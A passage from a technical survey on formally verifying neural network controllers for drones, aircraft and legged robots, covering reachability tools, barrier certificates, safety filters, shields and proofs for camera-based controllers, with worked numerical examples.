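so a program can handle a neuron in the same way as a moving object. Verisig translates a whole network into a hybrid system, with roughly one set of equations for each layer, and attaches it to the equations of the machine. Flow*, an existing tool that uses Taylor models, then analyses both together.

Ivanov and colleagues used this method to prove that a quadrotor would reach its goal without hitting obstacles. The quadrotor's network imitated a *model predictive controller*, which plans a short way ahead and keeps updating the plan. In their tests on another problem, the time to analyse a network grew in proportion to its number of layers. An older method, which approximates each sigmoid with straight lines, was faster for small networks, but its analysis time grew exponentially with the number of layers. POLAR, a later tool, passes Taylor models directly through the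 network's layers by approximating the neurons with polynomials.

The error intervals still grow. They have more chances to grow when the controller acts more often, and the polynomials are less accurate when the starting set is larger. Splitting the starting set helps, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Advisories cause a different problem, because the output of a network that selects from a list can change abruptly. If a set of states crosses the border between "climb" and "descend", the tool has to track each possibility as a separate set. Two possibilities at each of ten steps make 1,024 sequences. The cell method avoids this growth by merging sequences that arrive in the same cell, but it rounds sets outwards and so overestimates which states can be reached.

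### What the tools could prove in 2026

The 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe shows how far such tools have come. CROWN-Reach uses Flow* for the physics and linear bounds for the network, and JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the physics. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a related way of describing curved sets with polynomials. The table shows four of the problems:

| Problem | State variables | Time covered | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
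|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 30 | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | 20 | no proof | 67 s | 14 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | partial proof, 227 s | no proof | no proof |

The hardest problems here have only four variables. For the pole, CORA reduced the range of every starting variable to 40% of its required width, which left less than 3% of the original starting set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps, one every 0.02 seconds, may cause the difficulty. JuliaReach could prove safety in the docking problem only after halving the range of starting speeds.

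The largest successful proof was for the quadrotor with twelve state variables, over five seconds and 50 control steps. However, only its positions and velocities could vary at the start. All three angles and all three rotation rates began at exactly zero, so the starting set had six dimensions, and the proof does not cover a drone that starts with even a slight tilt. The 2025 competition had the same problems and essentially the same results, apart from some large gains in speed for JuliaReach.

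For VerticalCAS, which was also in the competition, the task was to prove that the aircraft keep their vertical separation for ten steps whatever permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. With three choices at each step, there can be up to 59,049 sequences. The organisers allowed tools that couldn't handle this to assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. With an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for the middle choice but found a violation for the other, so a proof that assumes one pilot behaviour may not hold for another.

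The controller's timing can change the verification result. Three tools proved that a controller brings a single pendulum into the required range in time. A fourth, immrax, found a violation because it models the network as updating its command continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. Each result is correct for the timing used in the analysis, so only one of them can apply to a given machine.

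### Certificates

Instead of following the system through time, a verifier can check a *barrier certificate*. This is a function B of the state that must satisfy three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero, it is decreasing over time.

To become unsafe, the system would have to go from a negative or zero value of B to a positive one, which it can't do because B is falling whenever it reaches zero. The proof holds for all future time, and no errors build up from one step to the next.

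For the drone and the wall, let B = v²/6 − d. This is the stopping distance at a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, minus the distance to the wall. If the network actually brakes at 4 whenever B is zero, then B changes at the rate

(v/3) · (−4) + v = −v/3,

which is negative as long as the drone is moving. With the full stopping distance v²/8, the rate would be exactly zero, so the strict condition would fail. The certificate needs some braking power in reserve.

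For most systems nobody knows a suitable formula, so researchers train a second network to serve as B. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) train it together with the controller. They choose sample points throughout the state space and penalise both networks wherever one of the conditions fails. In their running example, a car has to follow a straight line, and the two state variables are its distance from the line and the error in its direction. The controller has five hidden neurons and the certificate has ten. The training points form a 256 by 256 grid.

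When the penalty reaches zero, the conditions hold at the sample points but perhaps not between them, so a solver has to check them over the whole region. If the check is sound, any certificate that passes is valid however the networks were trained, though a bad training method may fail to produce one.

A *Lyapunov function* similarly proves stability. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every motion, so the system must settle at the target. Verifiers can check either kind of function by *branch and bound*, here meaning bound propagation with input splitting, applied to the controller, the dynamics and the function together.

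The certificates that tools checked in the 2026 neural network verification competition were for systems with at most six state variables, while reachability analysis has handled a quadrotor with twelve. One reason for the difference may be that a certificate has to hold throughout a region, whereas a reachability proof only has to cover the states that can arise from a small starting set.

### Training controllers that are easier to verify

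Small changes in a network can make a proof much easier, so some researchers train networks to be easier to verify. Training on sets of states, instead of the usual single points, can help a lot. Of the competition's two robot controllers, CORA verified the one trained on points in 412 seconds and the one trained on sets in 2 seconds.

The advantage also appeared with tools other than CORA. CROWN-Reach had to cut the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller but only 25 for the other. JuliaReach proved the other controller safe in 8 seconds but couldn't verify the ordinary one.

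The choice of input coordinates can also make verification easier. Julian and Kochenderfer first described the intruder's position by distance and angle, but this made the computed regions for the next second too large. They therefore used horizontal coordinates to train the HorizontalCAS networks that they verified. These coordinates contain the same information, but the computed regions fit the cells more closely.

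A controller that is easy to prove safe may still perform poorly. Zhao and colleagues found that their controllers usually respected the safety limits but could be unstable, so they added a penalty for instability during training. Robustness doesn't guarantee safety. In the competition, two tools proved that the "less robust" double pendulum controller met its requirement, but the "more robust" one violated its own. The "more robust" controller had to stay within tighter limits, and it broke them when every variable started at its highest permitted value.

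## Can a small model keep an unverified controller safe?

The closed-loop proofs described so far handle systems with up to about twelve state variables, and none of them covers a controller that steers by camera. Engineers can still use such a controller without proving anything about the network itself. They put a *safety filter* between the controller and the machine, which passes safe commands through and changes dangerous ones as little as possible. They prove that the machine stays safe whatever commands the controller sends, as with the rule for a safe gap between cars. The filter can use a reduced-order model containing only the variables relevant to safety, so the proof doesn't get harder as the network grows, but it depends on how closely the real machine follows the reduced model.

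### The barrier condition

Let z be the state of the reduced model and v its command. For a drone, z could be its position and v the velocity it should fly at. Let h(z) be positive at safe states, zero on the boundary of the safe set and negative outside it. (The barrier certificates described earlier use the opposite sign.) The filter allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −α h(z),

where α is a positive number that the designer picks. Far from the boundary, h may fall fast. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. Even if h always falls as fast as the condition allows, it shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt) and never reaches zero.

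If some available command satisfies the condition at every safe state, h is a *control barrier function*. A barrier certificate applies to one fixed controller, but a control barrier function shows only that safe commands exist. The filter has to pick one. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, write this choice as a small optimisation problem. If the controller asks for v_des, the filter finds the v that

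minimises |v − v_des|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h(z).

When v is a velocity, dh/dt equals a · v, where a is the slope of h in each direction. The solution is then a short formula. If v_des meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it outputs

v = v_des + a (−αh − a · v_des) / |a|²,

which adds just enough velocity in the direction that increases h.

Suppose a drone is flying near a wall, h is its distance from the wall, and α is 1 per second. At 3 metres, the drone may approach at up to 3 metres per second. If the network commands 5 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 3. At 1 metre, the limit is 1 metre per second. The filter does not change motion parallel to the wall.

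The filter's model has to be accurate, though. Taylor and colleagues used a Segway model with four state variables: position, speed, tilt and rate of tilt. Their barrier function contains only the tilt and its rate, because the Segway was required not to tip too far or too fast. When they changed the Segway's mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% without updating the filter's model, the filter no longer kept the Segway within its limits.

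### From the small model to the real machine

A low-level controller has to turn the filter's velocity commands into rotor speeds, so the drone follows the commands with a delay. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) proved that the filter's guarantee can hold despite this delay. Compton and colleagues restate the theorem in a general form.

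Let x be the full state and e the tracking error in velocity. The theorem needs a *tracking function* V(x), which is never smaller than |e| and satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −λV.

This means that the tracking error stays below a limit that shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). The theorem then makes four further assumptions:

- If we give the reduced model the machine's actual velocity as its command, it reproduces the motion of z exactly.
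- The slope of h is never steeper than some number C.
- The tracking rate λ is greater than α.
- The machine starts in the set S where (λ − α)h ≥ CV.

Under these assumptions, the real machine never leaves the safe set.

The proof takes only a few lines. The filter ensures that h would fall no faster than αh if tracking were perfect. Tracking error can make it fall faster by at most C|e|, and hence by at most CV:

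dh/dt ≥ −αh − CV.

Now let H = (λ − α)h − CV. Combining the inequalities for h and V gives

dH/dt ≥ −αH,

which is the barrier condition again, but for the full machine. If H is nonnegative at the start, it stays nonnegative, and since V is never negative, neither is h. Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms*, derive nearly the same H from a general theory of how to join layers of control, so the theorem doesn't depend on a lucky choice of function.

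The assumption about exact motion holds automatically when z is position and v is velocity, as in the earlier quadrotor example. The bound on the slope is also mild, since distance changes by one metre per metre moved, which makes C equal to 1. Designers can usually satisfy λ > α by choosing a smaller α, which makes the machine approach obstacles more slowly. The set S excludes states that are safe only if tracking is perfect. On the boundary, where h is zero, S allows no tracking error.

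The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the error shrinks towards zero. Compton and colleagues write that this never holds in practice. For example, a drone in a steady wind may always fly a little slower than commanded. Cohen and colleagues allow a leftover error, but this makes the guaranteed set somewhat larger, as described earlier.

It's also hard to find V and λ. The filter can run without them, but checking the theorem's assumptions requires at least some bounds on V and λ. Many robots come with a low-level controller that the manufacturer doesn't explain or that is itself a neural network. For such cases, Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a very small α and raising it until the robot performs well enough. This is sensible engineering, but the evidence that α is small enough then comes from tests.

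Two other approaches address this gap. Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, train a neural network as V on recordings from a UR5e robot arm and use it to estimate the arm's tracking rate. They also bound how often the arm violates the exponential condition, so their safety condition is probabilistic. *Constructive Safety-Critical Control for a Class of Underactuated Systems* (2026) builds a tracking certificate by hand for each layer of the controller, which gives an explicit formula for the full machine's barrier function. This method works for a class of machines with fewer independent controls than directions of motion, and it needs a model of their mechanics.

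### A drone that responds too slowly

Suppose a drone starts at rest, 1 metre from a wall at x = 0. The network commands the drone to fly into the wall, and with α = 1 the filter changes the command to a velocity of −x. In the reduced model, the drone's distance from the wall after t seconds is e^(−t) metres, so it provably never reaches the wall.

The real drone's velocity w moves towards the commanded velocity at a rate k:

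dw/dt = −k(w + x).

Since w is the rate of change of x, the distance satisfies

d²x/dt² + k dx/dt + kx = 0.

With k = 4, the solution is x(t) = (1 + 2t)e^(−2t). This is always positive, so the drone never reaches the wall. With k = 1, the solution oscillates:

x(t) = e^(−t/2) (cos 0.87t + 0.58 sin 0.87t).

It reaches zero after about 2.4 seconds, when the drone is still moving at 0.3 metres per second. Without a wall to stop it, the drone would overshoot by about 0.16 metres. Both cases use the same filter and the same proof about the reduced model.

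For a drone that starts at rest, k must be at least 4α. The slow drone is therefore safe if the designer lowers α to 0.25, but it then takes 7.8 seconds to come within 10 centimetres of the wall, compared with 1.9 seconds for the fast drone with α = 1. Cohen and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated a quadrotor flying around a cylinder with an off-the-shelf tracking controller. The quadrotor broke the safety condition with α = 2 but not with α = 1 or 0.5.

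The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and it doesn't cover the fast drone's start. The filter commands −1 metre per second while the drone is at rest, so the initial error is 1 and the start is in S only if λ is at least 2. The error is (1 − 2t)e^(−2t), which shrinks slightly too slowly to meet that condition. The drone is safe anyway, partly because it starts out slower than commanded, but the theorem can't use this because V measures only the size of the error, not its direction. If the low-level controller also accounted for how the command was about to change, the error would be e^(−4t), so λ would be 4 and the same start would lie well inside S.

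### Simulating the full machine

Compton and colleagues correct the filter by simulating the full model a short way ahead. They tighten the barrier condition by an amount δ:

dh/dt ≥ −α h(z) + δ(x).

In the drone example, this means the drone approaches the wall at αx − δ instead of αx. The correction depends on the full state, although the filter still chooses a command for the small model. A program starts with δ = 0, simulates the full machine under the filter, and finds the worst violation of the original barrier condition. It then raises δ in proportion to that violation and simulates again. Ideally, this finds the smallest δ that prevents all violations, so the machine slows down no more than necessary.

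A suitable δ provably exists even if the tracking error never vanishes. If V satisfies only dV/dt ≤ −λV + μ, the error may settle at μ/λ. With λ = 4 and μ = 0.4, the drone's error may settle at 0.1 metres per second, and a constant δ of 0.1 is enough. The starting state must still allow for the initial error. A δ that varies with the state can be smaller most of the time.

The researchers tested the method on ARCHER, a robot that hops on one leg. Its 16 state variables describe its position, orientation, velocity, angular velocity and the speeds of three flywheels that control its tilt. The filter's model contains only two horizontal coordinates and treats the robot as a point that can move at any commanded velocity. This is a poor description of ARCHER, which can't change its horizontal velocity in the air.

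The robot had to cross a cluttered area. With the plain filter, it violated the safety condition several times. It stayed safe throughout when δ was computed by simulation or by a neural network. The simulations were slow, so the robot could update δ only about 5 times per second, which was not often enough to follow the changes within a single hop. The network updated δ 100 times per second, and its δ rose during each flight and dropped when the foot touched the ground.

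Cohen and colleagues had also steered ARCHER safely around obstacles, using joystick commands chosen without regard to them. They used no prediction, but their filter had an extra safety term and a low α of 0.4. A slow approach to obstacles can therefore replace the correction, at least on some courses. Neither experiment shows how often the robot would fail over many runs.

Learning δ weakens the guarantee. The safety theorem assumes the exact δ, which must prevent violations at all future times. The online program simulates only a limited time ahead and takes one correction step before the robot moves on, and the network approximates the results of such simulations. Compton and colleagues train the network with a loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, and they vary the robot's centre of mass in simulation because its exact position is uncertain. These measures make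 dangerous errors less likely but do not rule them out. In one simulated example, the researchers also cap the training targets at 5 because the true δ jumps to infinity at states from which no correction can prevent a violation.

The filter was supposed to make proofs about networks unnecessary, but it now contains an unverified network. The method of Taylor and colleagues has the same problem. They learn the difference between the real rate of change of h and the model's, and note that the system becomes less safe if the learned estimate is wrong. Restoring a full proof would require a bound on the network's error at every relevant state, which for ARCHER means across a region with up to 16 dimensions.

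### A tracking bound computed in advance

FaSTrack, a framework by Mo Chen, Sylvia Herbert and colleagues, bounds the tracking error before the machine moves. It sets up a Hamilton-Jacobi game in which the small model's inputs are chosen to widen the gap between the two models and the full model's inputs are chosen to narrow it. The solution gives the largest gap that can open and a tracking controller that keeps the gap within that bound. During flight, a planner uses only the small model and enlarges every obstacle by that bound.

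For example, suppose the planner's point moves along a line at up to 2 metres per second and can reverse instantly, while the drone can accelerate at up to 4 metres per second squared. When the point reverses from full speed, the drone needs one second to match its velocity, and their relative position changes by 2 metres in that time. At best, the drone trails the point by 1 metre before the reversal and ends up 1 metre on the other side, so the bound is 1 metre. In general, the bound is V²/a for a planner speed V and a drone acceleration a, so halving the planner's speed reduces it to 25 centimetres.

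A drone 40 centimetres wide would need a doorway 2.4 metres wide at the higher speed and 90 centimetres wide at the lower one. It needs this room even when it is tracking perfectly, because the bound has to cover every plan. The allowance in a barrier-based filter depends on the current error, so it can be much smaller when the drone is tracking well.

FaSTrack computes its tracking bound, whereas users of the barrier theorem often have to assume one. The computation uses the full model, so the grid limits described earlier apply. It is practical for models that split well into smaller parts, such as the ten-variable quadrotor near hover, but not for a humanoid. Cohen and colleagues describe their problem as the converse of FaSTrack's, because they take the tracking controller as given and look for commands it can follow safely.

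### Robots with legs

It is harder to find h for a cluttered room than for the wall example. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (Bahati, Bena and Ames, 2025) computes h from a map of the space around the robot by solving *Poisson's equation*. The equation fixes the total curvature of h at every point in free space, and h must be zero on every obstacle's surface. In a corridor 2 metres wide with a curvature of −2, the solution is h = y(2 − y), where y is the distance from one wall. It is zero at both walls and highest in the middle. The same calculation works for obstacles of any shape and gives a single smooth function.

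Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, use this method on a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their reduced model has three variables, two for position and one for the direction the robot faces. A filter that considers only the present moment can get stuck. If the goal lies straight behind a pillar, the closest safe command to "go forward" may be to stand still. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore use two layers. One plans a safe path for the next few moments, and the other applies the barrier condition to the command that the robot is about to carry out. The robots then had to dodge rolling balls. The table gives the percentage of trials without a collision:

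| Test | Planning only | Barrier condition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, one ball at 1.0 m/s | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Go2, one ball at 1.5 m/s | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Go2, two balls at 1.0 m/s | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| Go2, three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| G1, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 60 | 100 | 100 |

The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests only about ten trials per entry, so small differences are weak evidence. Even so, using both layers was never worse than using one.

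The collisions don't contradict the paper's theorem, which assumes that the robot tracks velocity commands accurately. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the failures of the barrier condition, when it is used alone, partly to its short-sightedness and partly to input limits, which the reduced model leaves out. Suppose a ball rolls straight at a robot that can back away at no more than 1 metre per second. If the ball moves at 1.5 metres per second and α is 1, the condition requires the robot to retreat at 1.5 − d metres per second, where d is the distance in metres. Once the ball is within half a metre, the robot can't retreat that fast, but the condition can still be met in the reduced model because it has no speed limit. A filter that accounted for the limit would have to react earlier, and for a fast enough ball there might be no safe command.

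Three variables are also too few for many tasks. A walking robot can be modelled as a single shape on the floor, but a robot arm can hit something with its hand, elbow or forearm. In *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026) therefore extend the Poisson method to three-dimensional space and constrain the whole arm. They note that the large number of constraints causes theoretical and computational difficulties. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) filters a humanoid's joint motions with an idealised model and treats the mismatch with the full dynamics as a disturbance. This model leaves out forces and torques but still has more than a handful of variables.

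A robot with many constraints may have no command that satisfies them all. A humanoid reaching into a shelf, for example, might have to move its elbow left to avoid one board and right to avoid another. *Rethinking Robot Safety* (Chen, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon thesis, proposes an algorithm for such cases. A real humanoid using the algorithm avoided collisions in several cluttered environments. But the barrier theorem doesn't apply when no command satisfies every constraint, so the evidence for safety in these cases comes from the experiments.

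Engineers can also use the filter during training. In *CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025), a network learns by trial and error while a filter corrects its commands, and unsafe behaviour reduces the network's reward. A G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter at run time. The filter then no longer interferes with the network, but it also no longer guarantees safety, so the robot again depends on an unverified network.

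### Shields

Computer scientists call a similar component a *shield*, usually when the controller chooses from a list of actions. The shield checks each proposed action against a logical specification, such as "never collide", and replaces it if necessary.

For example, take the earlier drone that decides once a second whether to coast or brake, and that needs at most v²/8 metres to stop from speed v. A shield can allow coasting only if the drone will still have room to brake a second later, which means

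d > v + v²/8.

At 8 metres per second, the drone may coast if it is more than 16 metres from the wall. Otherwise the shield makes it brake, so it always has room to stop, whatever the network outputs.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues show why testing is a poor substitute for verification in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They trained more than 250 agents on each of two simple navigation tasks and selected the five best for each. In one task, the selected agents had no collisions in 100 random trials. But for each of these agents, a verifier found inputs that would make it hit a wall, and none of the hundreds of agents was safe on every input.

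When Corsi and colleagues measured these five agents again, they found collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and zero with one. The shield replaced 5% to 11% of actions. It also made the agents 31 to 40 times slower, because it had to check every action, even though most were already safe. That delay might be too long for a robot that has to react within milliseconds.

Combining the shield with a network verifier reduces the computation it needs. Before deployment, the verifier divides the possible inputs into regions where the agent is provably safe and regions where it may not be. The shield then runs only when the input lies in a region without a proof. In one task there were about 60,000 such regions on average, and searching them all would take too long, so the program merges them into fewer, simpler ones. Because this approach needs a proof about parts of the network, it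 is practical only if the network has few inputs, a restriction that ordinary shields do not have.

A shield can handle many more state variables if the system is linear. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) leave the neural controller unverified and verify a set of simple linear controllers that can take over from it. At each step, the shield computes the possible next states under the network's action. If any of them lies outside the region from which the linear controllers can keep the system safe, a linear controller chooses the action instead. They verified systems with more than 800 dimensions without reducing the number of variables. The sets of possible states remain manageable because each step only multiplies them by a matrix and adds bounded noise. For a nonlinear system, the noise would also have to cover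 the error of the linear approximation. Some of the guarantees are only probabilistic or end after a fixed number of steps.

### Reading the variables from an image

A filter needs the values of its few variables, and a robot with a camera has to extract them from an image. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) combines this extraction with a filter. A network receives the whole image and learns by trial and error, while an object detector finds the positions of the few objects that the safety constraint depends on, such as the robot and the obstacles. The constraint, proved in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, then determines which actions the network may try. The network can use any detail in the image to perform its task, but the proof concerns only the positions.

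This protects the machine during training too, when the network still makes many bad choices. However, the machine can't use any strategy that the constraint forbids, including some that would actually be safe. Corsi and colleagues add that a shield's replacement action is safe but not necessarily good for the task.

The proof also assumes that the extracted positions are correct. If their errors are small and bounded, the filter can allow for them. Suppose the drone's measured distance may be wrong by up to half a metre, and it estimates its speed from two images taken one second apart. The speed may then be wrong by up to 1 metre per second. At a measured speed of 8 metres per second, the filter has to allow for a true speed of 9 and a wall half a metre closer than it appears. The drone must therefore start braking when the wall appears to be 19.6 metres away, instead of 16.

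Such a margin doesn't help if the detector misses an object completely. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared their robot's obstacle map with an overhead video while a ball rolled through the scene. A map made directly from single laser scans marked 11% of the occupied cells. A standard method that builds up confidence over time marked 25%, and their own method, which also smooths the scans, marked 98%. The filter computes h from this map, so a robot can satisfy the barrier condition and still walk into an object missing from the map.

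## What can be proved when the controller sees images?

A safety filter that reads positions from a camera can fail if the reading is wrong, so a full proof also has to cover the step from image to reading. Whether an aircraft taxiing at a steady speed stays on the runway depends on two state variables, its distance from the centreline and its heading. The camera image may have thousands of pixel values. We can easily write down the set of all states within 10 metres of the centreline, but we have no formula for the set of all images that a camera could take from there.

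Cheng, Huang and colleagues note in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that verifying a controller over every possible image always produces counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without texture, because no camera would record them. Allowing only small changes to the pixels of a recorded image doesn't help much, since turning the camera slightly can change every pixel a lot.

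Researchers therefore model how a state produces an image. Let P(x, e) be the image that the camera takes in state x and environment e, where e stands for light, weather and everything else that affects the picture. With C as the controller and f as the dynamics, the closed loop is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), C(P(x(t), e(t)))).

If we replace P with a model that a program can analyse, the model and controller together form one function from a few numbers to a command, so the methods for controllers that read state variables apply. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes this as projecting the problem from image space to a lower-dimensional state space. The proof applies to the model's images, and it covers the real machine only if the model includes every image that the real camera could take.

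### Training a network to draw the runway

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network to produce the images the controller sees. Their aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. The controller estimates the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ from a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, then steers by the rule −0.74p − 0.44θ.

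The image generator has four inputs: the state variables p and θ, and two *latent variables*, which are numbers with no fixed meaning that allow different images to be generated for the same state. The latent variables should account for differences such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images, alongside a second network trained to distinguish generated images from the originals. They then trained a simpler network to imitate the generator, because most verifiers can't handle the generator's architecture.

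The proof uses the cell method, dividing each of the two state variables into 128 ranges to give 16,384 cells. In each cell, the network verifier must also account for every permitted value of the latent variables.

The aircraft provably stays on the runway wherever on it the aircraft starts, as long as its heading error is fairly small. It probably can't turn in time if it is near the edge and pointing outwards. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

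These results hold for the generated images. To see how well those images cover the originals, Katz and colleagues used the verifier to find the closest image that the generator could produce to each training image. This showed that another version of the generator was faulty because it drew only the gaps between centreline dashes. In the version they used, the worst match differed from the original mainly by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

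The check has two weaknesses. First, a network can respond differently to two images that match closely but not exactly. The proof would have to allow for small pixel changes around every generated image, which Katz and colleagues leave to future work. Second, the training images come from a single 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator. If none of them shows a shadow or a wet surface, the generator can match them all and still never produce either.

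### Larger networks and smaller errors

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced two sources of overestimation in this method. The original program treats the heading and the steering angle within a cell as unrelated. Cai and colleagues preserve the link between them by analysing the generator, controller and dynamics together. They also join two or more time steps into one large network, so the program rounds outwards to whole cells less often. For the taxiing aircraft, the final set of reachable cells shrank from 661 to 240.

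The second example is a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle. Its controller has convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, and the state variables are distance and speed. The program divides the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. Simulations found a crash in 3,463 of these. When the program took one step at a time, it couldn't prove any of the other cells safe, not even those where the car was almost at rest 60 metres from the stopped vehicle.

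Rounding explains this. In one control step of 0.05 seconds, such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres, but that can take it across the edge of its cell, and the program must then add the whole next cell to the computed set. After 99 steps the computed set reaches the obstacle, while the real car has moved less than 1.5 metres. With three steps joined together, the program proved 2,669 cells safe.

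Cai and colleagues found that a slower controller was easier to verify. Reducing the control rate from 20 to 5 commands per second cut the share of cells without an answer from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car moved further between roundings. The number of cells with a simulated crash rose by only 4.4%. Cai and colleagues also obtained proofs for a controller with transformer layers.

The braking generator has four latent variables, each kept within 0.01 of zero. This probably allows little variation in the images, and Cai and colleagues write that wider ranges would require further gains in speed. They also say that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, but they see the method as a way to go beyond simulation and testing.

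### One image for each state

Latent variables make proofs harder because the verifier has to allow for every combination of their values, including some that produce images no camera would produce. Katz and colleagues had already narrowed the range of their latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced strange artefacts near the limits. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove latent variables altogether by using a *deterministic world model*, a network that generates exactly one image for each state.

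The image generator is trained to be accurate where errors would affect the controller. Those places are found by covering one small patch of an image at a time and measuring how much the controller's command changes. The training loss then gives errors in sensitive patches more weight than errors in the background. A second loss term penalises any difference between the controller's commands for the generated and original images.

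Geng and colleagues tested the model on a braking car and three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill and swinging a pendulum. The model's errors in the controller's command were 1.6 to 16.9 times smaller than those of a generator with latent variables, and the computed bounds on how safely each system behaves were 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

They also choose more carefully how to split a set of starting states. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe states, the program cuts it along the estimated boundary between them. Otherwise, it tries cutting the cell in half along each variable, simulates the system from the centre of each half, and picks the variable for which the controller's commands differ most.

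This matters for variables that the property doesn't mention. The pole's property concerns only its angle, and a single image doesn't show the cart's speed. But the speed determines where the cart will be in the next images, so it affects later commands. The program therefore chose speed for 34% of its splits. After 800 seconds, 8% of the starting set remained unsettled, compared with 22% when the program split every variable at once. For the braking car with four variables, 56% remained unsettled. These proofs cover 20 control steps, which is 0.4 seconds for the pole and 2 seconds for the car.

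A model that generates one image per state can't represent changes in weather. On a road, the same distance and speed can occur in bright sun or heavy rain, and the latent variables at least gave the generator a way to represent this difference. The benchmarks don't require that, since their "real" images also come from simulators and depend almost entirely on the state. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates hold only for the modelled loop, and that the model may work poorly with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in light.

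### Deriving pixels from geometry

If engineers know the shape of the scene, they can calculate the image instead of learning it. Suppose a drone's camera faces a black sign 1 metre tall, and the sign appears 100/d pixels tall at a distance of d metres. If d is between 9 and 10, the sign appears between 10 and 11.1 pixels tall. Pixels within 5 rows of its centre must be black, pixels more than 5.6 rows above or below it must show the background, and only the pixels in between are uncertain. A verifier can pass these limits on each pixel through the controller's network to get limits on the command.

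*NNLander-VeriF*, an earlier method for landing aircraft, derives exact constraints of this kind but allows only one type of change to the image. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, handle scenes in which several objects move differently. For example, when a robot has two linked arms, the image of the first arm rotates with the first joint, while the image of the second rotates with the second joint and also shifts with the end of the first arm. Their method bounds each object's pixels separately and then layers the objects over the background.

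The resulting sets provably contain every state the modelled system can reach. The controllers received colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers, and bounding one such image took between 4 and 26 seconds. The sets were useful for several time steps but grew looser over time, especially for the second arm.

This method assumes that someone can divide the scene into objects and describe how each one moves. That is possible for a simulated pole on a white background, and perhaps for a runway with painted lines, but much harder for a street with trees. Estornell and colleagues write that using the method on real machines would require further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

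### Bounding the error instead of the image

A proof can also leave the image out. Suppose a network estimates the drone's distance from a wall, and we know only that its error is never more than 10% of the true distance. The drone flies at 8 metres per second and needs 8 metres to stop. It brakes fully as soon as the estimate drops to 10 metres. At a true distance of 9 metres, the estimate is at most 9.9, so the drone has started to brake by then and stops at least 1 metre from the wall. The argument doesn't depend on what the image looks like or how large the network is.

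It matters that the error bound shrinks as the drone approaches the wall. At 100 metres, a 10% error is 10 metres. If we allowed a 10-metre error at every distance, the drone might not detect the wall until it hit it.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) calls such a bound a *perception contract* if it meets two conditions. The estimate must lie in the set that the contract allows in every relevant state and environment, and the system must be safe whichever estimates in that set it receives. Together, these conditions imply that the real system is safe. The second condition is an ordinary verification problem with few variables. The first concerns the network and the real world, and nobody can prove it for a large vision system.

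*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) starts from the second condition. It calculates the largest error that the controller can tolerate, then measures how often the network stays within it. For the drone, the limit is 25%, because 10/1.25 = 8. Hsieh and colleagues applied the method to a lane-keeping car, whose network reads colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, and to a farm robot that drives between rows of corn. More than 90% of the network's estimates fell within the tolerable error in some conditions, but the match was poor in others. They acknowledge that the method replaces the problem of verifying the network with the problem of showing that the bound describes it, and they offer only statistical evidence that it does.

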